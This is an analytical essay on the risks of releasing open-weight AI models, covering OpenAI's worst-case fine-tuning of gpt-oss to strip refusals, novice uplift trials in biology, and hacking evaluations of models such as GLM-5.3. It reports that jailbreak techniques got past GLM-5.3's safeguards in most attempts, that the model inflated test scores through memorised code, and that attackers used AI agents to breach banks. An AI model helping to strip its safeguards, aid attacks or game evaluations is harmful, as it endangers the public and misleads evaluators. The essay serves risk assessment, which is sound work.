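In August 2025, OpenAI ran a worst-case test of gpt-oss on the assumption that the model's safeguards would fail. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and more than a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's most effective methods to train gpt-oss further in biology and hacking.

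They compared gpt-oss with three open Chinese models (DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3) to show what people could already download. They also compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 to show how far it was from the frontier. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, because a patient attacker might get round the public version's refusals.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, but often by a small margin. In SecureBio's outside tests, it scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above R1. It answered written questions well and beat the experts' score on one set. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

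The extra training improved hacking much less. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals made no difference. Most of its failures came from poor use of time and tools, and rarely from a lack of security knowledge. None of the models, including o3, could break into the practice networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75 per cent of the problems in the hardest contests. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would probably attract attention first.

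Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the Chinese open models they compared it with, so they probably overstated slightly how much gpt-oss added. But they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do in absolute terms, because they used fairly simple software around the model and limited training data, and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

The test also describes the risk only as it stood in August 2025, because people can use newer methods to retrain and re-equip an old model. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, thinks much of the danger lies in the harness, the software around a model that lets it run programs and use files. With a better harness, the same weights could score higher if OpenAI repeated its test today.

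The result is also not evidence about later models. By September 2026, GLM-5.3 could build working cyberattacks almost as often as Mythos in Anthropic's tests. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might eventually reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means a model could give a novice meaningful help with making a known threat. Developers would then need new safeguards to keep releasing models safely.

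Harmful fine-tuning has lasted better as a test method than the result it produced. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open model. The paper also calls managing these risks an "area of mutual interest" because the models cross borders so easily.

### What could count towards release

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the worked example, filters certain virology texts out of its training data and retrains it, and its score falls from 58 to 35, below the threshold of 50. The reviewers should fine-tune it on whatever virology papers an attacker could easily collect, let it search the internet, and test it again. If its score returns to 58, the filtering has achieved nothing that matters for release. If its score stays below 50 unless the reviewers commission a specialist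 collection of papers, the filtering offers some protection and could reasonably count in Heron's favour.

A model trained on mildly filtered data will probably fail such a test. OpenAI removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved its use of several biological datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had not restricted in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues got much stronger results by discarding almost everything their filter flagged. A developer also has to filter before the main training begins, so it needs to know the threshold months in advance. If it learns of the rule only when a finished model fails, it has to train another.

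Strict filtering of training data is plausible in biology because the dangerous knowledge is fairly specific. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, such as facts about particular pathogens, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. A developer can remove many of the dangerous facts and still have a useful model. An attacker who wants to restore them may need an expert to find and organise the material.

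Hacking differs from virology because it depends on ordinary programming. A model that attacks a program uses much the same knowledge of code and networks as a model that writes or repairs one, so removing that knowledge would ruin the model for programmers. The failures of gpt-oss also suggest that a model can get better at hacking just by getting better at planning and using tools, without more training data about hacking. An attacker can train a model further by having it practise on copies of real software, where a computer can often check at once whether an attack worked, whereas checking a result in virology may require a laboratory.

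Filtering out hacking would also hurt defenders. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) notes that the skills used to find and patch flaws can also help attackers exploit them. The company suspects that some skills, such as detecting intrusions, help defenders more, while others, such as evading detection, help attackers more. It is offering researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety projects, including attempts to improve a model's defensive skills without improving its offensive ones. If these attempts succeed, a developer might be able to publish a model that is much better at defence than attack.

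For now, strict filtering of training data could support the release of a model that would otherwise exceed a biology threshold, as long as the model stays below the threshold after fine-tuning and with access to search. Filtering would be a weak basis for releasing protein models when the data removed from their training is public. For hacking, no safeguard built into the weights has yet proved strong enough to justify release. Reviewers would instead have to rely on tests showing that the model is not dangerous with its safeguards removed, on evidence that it adds little to what is already public, or on a delay long enough for defenders to fix the flaws it can find.

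## How much open weights add to biological misuse

A developer has little reason to filter training data strictly if the unfiltered model would hardly help anyone make a biological weapon. Most studies of whether AI helps people do this compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. They measure how much AI helps overall, not how much more help people would get from the publication of a particular model.

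### What a release adds to closed models

The risk that AI adds can differ from the risk that an open release adds. Suppose, as an invented example, that a novice with web search has a 2 per cent chance of completing some dangerous project, and a strong model without safeguards raises this to 4 per cent. AI then adds 2 points. Now suppose the model is closed, with safeguards that stop nine out of ten people who try to misuse it, and no open model is nearly as good. The one who gets through has a 4 per cent chance and the others still have 2, so the average is 2.2 per cent. If another developer then publishes an equally good open model, everyone has a 4 per cent chance. That release adds 1.8 points, and a second one like it would add nothing.

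In this simple calculation, the first open release adds the AI model's total help multiplied by the share of misusers whom the closed model's safeguards stop. If the safeguards stopped only half of misusers, the release would add 1 point. An open release therefore makes more difference when closed models are well protected.

Researchers could directly measure how much an open model adds by giving one group web search and closed models with their usual safeguards, and giving another group the same tools plus the open model with its refusals removed. The two main trials of 2026 instead compared AI with the internet alone. Their results are still useful because publishing a model can't add more help than the model provides over the internet alone.

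### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Earlier public studies had mostly asked people to write plans or look things up, and the few that included laboratory work had ten participants or fewer.

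The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though half came from the biological sciences. All received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off.

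Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. For each task, they received a goal but no instructions and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks, all with harmless materials, were measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people in each group who completed all three of the cell, DNA and virus tasks.

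| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

(Some of these percentages are worked out from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.)

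Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, about 80 per cent of AI users and 63 per cent of the others succeeded at this task, a statistically significant difference.

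Completion rates don't count partial progress, so the researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final one in assembling DNA. The researchers estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

The researchers also combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished. It deserves less weight than their preregistered one.

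### What the null result leaves open

The gap between 5.2 and 6.6 per cent is not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it, but this is far from proof that AI makes no difference. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

For the three core tasks, the interval for the ratio of completion rates with AI to those without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters, leaving it unchanged or more than doubling it. In percentage points, the interval runs from a fall of 9.9 to a rise of 6.9, so a true increase from 6.6 to 13 per cent would also be compatible with the results.

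The trial is evidence against very large effects, at least for novices using mid-2025 models in these conditions. When choosing the trial's size, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19 per cent of people would finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. These gains of 21 and 15 percentage points both lie well outside the interval. METR (2026), an article by one of the trial's authors, reports that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

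But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial therefore does not show that AI gives novices no help. For a weapon that could start a pandemic, doubling even a small chance of success might be unacceptable.

Real attackers would also face different conditions. They would have to find their own laboratory and materials, which the trial supplied, and carry out a whole project instead of separate tasks. But unlike the participants, they could study at home, ask other people for help and take longer than eight weeks. The trial included no trained biologists, who may gain more from AI because they can recognise bad advice and ask better questions.

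### Larger gains on written and computer tasks

AI helps novices much more with tasks that don't require laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of these did one computer task, with or without AI.

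Novices' accuracy on the written questions rose from about 5 per cent without AI to about 17 per cent with it. Their odds of success were 4.16 times as high with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference, but so few people answered the questions that other novices might do rather better or worse.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it. Experts, who could use the internet but not AI, scored 22 per cent. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41 per cent with AI and 10 per cent without it, while experts scored 31 per cent. Experts still outscored novices with AI on general molecular biology.

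AI did not help novices with one long virology problem, on which they scored 53 per cent with it and 58 per cent without it. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the scientific paper describing the method, and suspect that this removed AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's help may come from finding the right source, which a patient attacker might do with a search engine. But this result is less reliable than the others because participants' instructions were missing a section and some of the models refused to answer.

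Anthropic had run smaller trials that tested planning. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials showed notable gains, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to protect Claude Opus 4 more strictly.

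### Why tests and laboratory work disagree

Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, so models aren't tested on a beginner's confused questions. The laboratory participants had to work out what to ask, and often they probably couldn't tell whether the answer was wrong. Even on computer tasks, novices struggle to use AI well. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

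Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing or watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping. About 40 per cent of them never uploaded an image, so they never asked a model to look at their cells or equipment. People who used AI more were not significantly better at growing cells, which suggests that access to AI was not the main limit.

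A lack of tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain why LLMs failed to help novices in the lab. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reviews the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. It reports that a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and method, whereas a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

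Assembling DNA was the only task on which the AI group did worse, and the core sequence required it, so better advice on that task might raise the overall completion rate considerably. Only a new trial could show by how much, since people with the right instructions can still fail in the lab.

### Open models in 2026

People can now download models that do better on written biology tests than models from mid-2025 did. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI introduced its first open-weight model, Beam. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models, eight of them Chinese.

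| Written test | Expert reference score | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology | 21% | 52% | 56% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 49% | 59% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 38% | 48% (Kimi K3) |

All 13 models beat the experts' score on the pathogen test, even though the experts answered only questions in their own fields. The lowest-scoring model got 48 per cent, while models working alone in the study by Zhang and colleagues averaged 41 per cent on a test of the same name. The questions and settings may have differed, but the open models of 2026 probably do better on this kind of question than the closed models used in the two trials.

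Open models are less reliable at some longer computer tasks. Three of them succeeded on every attempt at dividing a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and reassemble. But the best average score for getting past software that screens DNA orders was 46 per cent, and Beam's was 28. AI judges marked these attempts and nobody ordered any DNA, so it is unknown whether a real supplier would have accepted the orders. Even partial success is worrying, because people who oppose limits on open release rely heavily on this kind of screening.

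Most of the models would help without any tampering, so an attacker would gain little from fine-tuning them to remove refusals. The company gave the models 398 high-risk requests from *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Muse Glimmer refused 77 per cent of the requests, Beam 65 per cent and gpt-oss 61 per cent, but no other model refused more than 36 per cent.

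Reflection AI also ran a small trial comparing two open models, which is closer to measuring what a release adds. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historic pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Moonshot's Kimi K3. An expert then marked the plans on 14 points.

Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user, who scored 56, accounted for most of the difference.

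The trial can't support the company's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help, because it had no group without AI and only ten people used each model. When one person in ten scores above zero, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. The trial is better, though still weak, evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3.

For its release policy, Beam's developer rates the model's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam makes no material difference compared with similar open models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly concludes that releasing an open model for programming was unlikely to add to the risk of a biological or chemical catastrophe. Such judgements can be correct for each release even as open models as a group become far more capable.

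### Specialised design models

Some biological models design proteins or genetic sequences instead of answering questions. Chan lists tools for protein engineering and for designing viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells) as especially high-risk, because they might help someone make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more people. These tools probably help trained biologists more than novices, since a better design is of little use to someone who can't carry it out.

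That division may not last. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems such as Biomni Lab, which make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences because they are trained on genetic data and laboratory protocols. If a general-purpose model can operate specialised tools for users, they need less expertise to benefit from those tools. A rule that covered only chatbots would therefore leave a gap, but extending it to every biological model would also cover a good deal of ordinary medical research.

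### What Anthropic concludes about its closed models

Anthropic uses a more absolute standard than Reflection AI does, with two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *BioTIER*, the lower threshold concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make non-novel weapons. The higher one concerns help for experts and the pursuit of novel weapons.

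Anthropic first added stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Participants in the laboratory trial used Opus 4, among other models. The trial's null result does not show that the precaution was a mistake, because the trial couldn't rule out a doubling of the completion rate.

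In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It also treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to that model's September system card. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its weaker Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons.

The company can sell access to models above the lower threshold because it keeps control of them. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how Fable's extra safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

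Anthropic can also look for misuse. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists who were using Claude for worrying biological research. These users already had scientific training, so neither of the main trials covers people like them.

### If an open model reaches the lower threshold

If an open model matched Claude Opus 5.5 in biology, then by Anthropic's reasoning its developer would have to assume that it could help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anyone who downloaded the model could easily bypass its safeguards. If no earlier open model were as good, the release would make available most of the help that closed models' safeguards had blocked.

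How much open weights add depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90 per cent of novices with AI gave no sign that the safeguards on mid-2025 models had hindered them. If closed models were still that easy to misuse, publishing an equally capable open model would add little. But the study's questions were not explicit requests for a weapon, and SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that closed models have since become harder to misuse. Such a release would therefore probably add more now than in 2025.

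If the United States and China adopted the capability reading and used Anthropic's lower threshold, neither could allow the release. Under the misuse reading, they could allow it if they trusted their other defences. Most of the benefit of a limit would come from holding back the first open model to reach that threshold, whichever country it came from.

No one knows whether an open model has already reached the lower threshold. Reflection AI did not include Claude in its comparison, and test scores alone don't show what a novice could achieve. But the best open models of 2026 probably match or exceed Opus 4 on written biology tests, so a developer who applied Anthropic's 2025 standard to them would have trouble ruling out the same kind of help. Their virology scores also confirm that a red line based on written tests would come too late.

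Laboratory trials would be a better basis for a threshold, but they are slow. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The article proposes about two trials a year, which researchers could use to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. If a trial found that a closed model raised the risk of misuse, its developer could tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk might be tolerable.

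The article acknowledges that this plan works only for releases that a developer can reverse. A developer that publishes weights would need the trial results before release, so it might have to delay the model, or test an earlier version and allow a margin for improvement. Reflection AI released Beam without a laboratory trial and is in the early stages of running trials for more capable models.

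## How much open weights add to cyberattacks and how long defenders have

Hacking ability is much quicker to test than laboratory skill, because testers can put a model in a practice network and see how far it gets. Within about two months of Z.ai publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, at least four organisations had tested how well the model attacks software. By then, investigators had also found it among the tools of a hacker who targeted South Korean banks.

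### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). According to Anthropic's article *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it was the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program or series of steps that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner wouldn't allow, such as reading private files. Anthropic gave the model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they would have a head start before attackers had a similar model. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

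The head start lasted less than five months. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, trained partly by having it practise hacking in controlled environments. The company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, giving only selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That schedule implied release around 28 August, and the download page, *GLM-5.3*, was online by 6 September.

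Z.ai said in its announcement that the model's abilities could help defenders find and repair weaknesses sooner but "also create clear dual-use risks", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The company treated those risks as a reason to delay publication, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable hacking models closed and make organisations register to use them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out.

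### Tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

British and American government institutes had tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a few weeks earlier. They released their joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model a flaw and measures how often the model can build a complete exploit. Because the model doesn't have to find the flaw, the test is most informative about attacks on flaws that are already public but that many owners haven't fixed.

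CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, which puts it ahead of Kimi K3. CAISI also estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models.

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. In these, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a hosting company's blog. With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. Simple techniques for getting round GLM-5.3's safeguards worked 64 to 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulations, but none worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

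Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open models as unsafe. It also chose the techniques used to compare the models' safeguards, and may already have trained Claude to resist them. The comparison matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through someone else's service, because anyone who runs an open model privately can get around its safeguards, however well they resist such techniques, as NIST (2026) notes.

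Anthropic's finding about the model's ability is easier to trust because testers with less at stake reached similar conclusions. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security research company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a harder test of 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a way into a simulated network, carry out a series of interdependent steps, and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and refused none of them. In the three it completed, it used one compromised application to reach internal services and coordinated its work across several machines, according to Pogorelec (2026),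 in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment. "At least once" is also a generous standard, since a real intruder may be caught on a failed attempt. Still, the difference between the two models is large enough to suggest that open models are further behind in long attacks than in building single exploits.

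Irregular found that memorised code may inflate some of the other scores. It hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had often seen the original code in training and could compare the altered version with its memory. Memorised code played some part in about 80 per cent of the successful attempts Irregular examined, though sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Memorisation may also have inflated GLM-5.3's score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a popular test of finding known flaws. Closed models also remember code, so this does not necessarily raise GLM-5.3's scores relative to its rivals'.

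Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked it about Irregular's report, and no public reply to Anthropic's findings has surfaced.

### How far behind open models are

The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. The most detailed estimate for hacking is four to seven months, from UK AISI's July paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

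The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones for someone with ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

The other was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It had 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it was poor at long projects in general. The networks had no defenders, so all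 the models would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

In these tests the lag depends on the length of the task, which fits Irregular's results. For GLM-5.3, CAISI later estimated a lag of about four months, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later estimated six to seven months using an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Both estimates fall within the British institute's range for GLM-5.2, so there is no clear sign that the gap has narrowed further since July.

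A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, because closed models are improving so fast. In February the British institute estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as an open model that is four months behind, and 2.8 times as long as one that is seven months behind. If the lag stays the same, though, people will probably be able to download a model as good as GPT-6 Astra by mid-2027.

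### Learning from closed models

The lag may be short partly because Chinese developers learn from American models. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of collecting billions of tokens of answers from American models, often through intermediaries that disguise who is asking. They call this the core of the companies' development strategy and say it shortens development significantly. The advisory offers no evidence about criminals using the resulting models.

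The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025. The agencies also work for a government that wants to protect its country's lead. If they are broadly right, though, American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking distillation, without any agreement with Beijing.

They would probably have to act together, because withholding one model does little to slow a rival that can learn from another. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, which should have made it hard to copy. But the British institute saw a similar jump in hacking ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that month, and the advisory says that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year.

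### The South Korean bank breaches

On 30 September, news broke that hackers had broken into several South Korean financial institutions. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, describes the breaches as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By late October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 companies that exposed the personal information of roughly 100,000 people. More than one attacker may have been responsible.

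*How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that Shinhan Bank had the largest known data breach among the big banks, with about 25,000 customers affected, compared with 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

The American security company CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and described them on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had left records of the AI sessions in folders open to the internet. The main tool was ARTEX, a Chinese program that uses a language model to look for weaknesses in a system and plan ways in. Companies normally use such programs to test their own defences.

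ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. The attacker also ran GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed Grok 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software that lets a model write and run programs, according to CrowdStrike's findings in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026).

CrowdStrike thinks the person who breached the South Korean banks may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong but can't confirm it (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools and a China suspect*). The attacker seems to have had little experience. When a reporter asked Adam Meyers, who oversees CrowdStrike's investigators, what the AI had enabled this person to do, he answered "All of it" (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). The AI found weaknesses in websites and carried out SQL injection, in which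 an attacker types database commands into a web form that should accept only ordinary text.

Weak security at the banks also helped the attacker, who got in through supporting systems for employees and loan brokers. Some banks had not tested these systems as thoroughly as their core systems. Meyers attributed the attack's success to "no security and poor hygiene" on the supporting systems.

### What the open models added

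Meyers' answer is about AI as a whole. The open models may have added much less, because the attacker had other options. Grok 4.6 is closed, and its safeguards evidently didn't stop the attacker from using it. Free programs have automated much of SQL injection for well over a decade. A novice still has to learn to use those programs, so AI probably helped a good deal, but a closed model with weak safeguards might have helped as much. CrowdStrike's published findings don't separate what each model contributed.

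The attacker may not even have needed open weights. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller that passes requests to AI models. If the reseller sent the requests to DeepSeek's own service, the attack could have happened in much the same way with a closed model. If the reseller was running its own copy, open weights made the service possible, and DeepSeek could not have cut it off.

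The breaches are also weak evidence for a red line at the frontier. The attacker mainly used one of DeepSeek's lighter models, and GLM-5.3 only supplemented it. A rule that stopped developers from publishing anything as good as Mythos Preview would have denied the attacker GLM-5.3, but ARTEX would have worked as before. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party called the breaches an early warning about open Chinese models, though they are perhaps stronger evidence of the danger of leaving websites untested.

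GLM-5.3 probably helps attackers more against harder targets. The Japanese comparison with GLM-5.2 is the closest available measure of how much the new model adds, since GLM-5.2 was already public, and a model that builds exploits twice as well makes a real difference against software with no easy way in. Some of that help was already available elsewhere. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can find many of the same flaws as Mythos without using such models. But those researchers are experts, and the worry about non-state actors is mostly that the models will help people without that expertise.

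A criminal who runs a model on their own machines also works unobserved. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to manage teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them with only occasional human attention. Developers of closed models have caught people doing this with their services. Investigators learned much of what they know about the South Korean attacker only because that person left the session records exposed.

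This makes the lack of known attacks hard to interpret. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert saw this as a reason to doubt calls for banning open models. The next day, CrowdStrike named GLM-5.3 among the South Korean attacker's tools. Lambert's point still partly holds, because the model played a minor part in that attack and no wave of attacks followed its release. But a month is a short time, and careful criminals would leave little evidence that they had used the model.

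The security company Deepwatch describes another real campaign, against governments, suppliers and financial systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The attackers used DeepSeek's V4-Pro to plan the campaign and Claude Code to run the commands. Deepwatch attributes the campaign to suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers, so a rule about non-state actors would not have covered it, however strictly the rule limited weights.

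### How much patching fits into the lag

Defenders benefit from the lag only if they can find flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed before an open model catches up. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a certain flaw in a widely used program, and an open model can find it L months later. Defenders get the closed model at once. They take f months to find the flaw and r months to write and test a patch. Half of the owners who still need the patch install it in the first h months, half of the rest in the next h months, and so on. When the open model arrives, the share of machines still vulnerable is

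share = 2^(−(L − f − r) / h)

If L is no longer than f + r, the patch isn't ready in time and every machine is vulnerable.

The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works. Finding the flaw and writing the patch take a month each. Half of the owners of ordinary machines install the patch each month. For equipment that is hard to take offline, such as hospital scanners or power grid controls, it takes four months for half of the owners to do so.

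| Lag | Ordinary machines still vulnerable | Hard-to-patch equipment still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 71% |
| 7 months | 3% | 42% |
| 10 months | 0.4% | 25% |

On these assumptions, cutting the lag from seven months to four leaves eight times as many ordinary machines vulnerable. A rule that delayed an open release by three months would have the opposite effect, but it would help a hospital or a power company less, because nearly half of the equipment there would still be vulnerable. Adding Z.ai's two-week delay to a four-month lag would reduce the share of ordinary machines still vulnerable from 25 to 18 per cent, and the share of hard-to-patch equipment from 71 to 65 per cent.

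In this calculation, finding and repairing flaws a month faster helps defenders as much as another month of lag, and a government can speed up that work without Beijing's consent. A month's delay sets defenders back by the same amount. Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws, and the people who maintain the affected programs can repair only so many at once. If they took three months to write a patch instead of one, a four-month lag would end before any owner could install it.

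The example is too favorable to defenders in two respects. It assumes that they all get the closed model on the first day, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so everyone else had to wait for help from them or for a similar model to go on sale. It also assumes that machines are safe until the open model is released, but a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then use a model that is good at building exploits to attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Chmura expected Mythos to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and expected more attacks on known but unpatched flaws.

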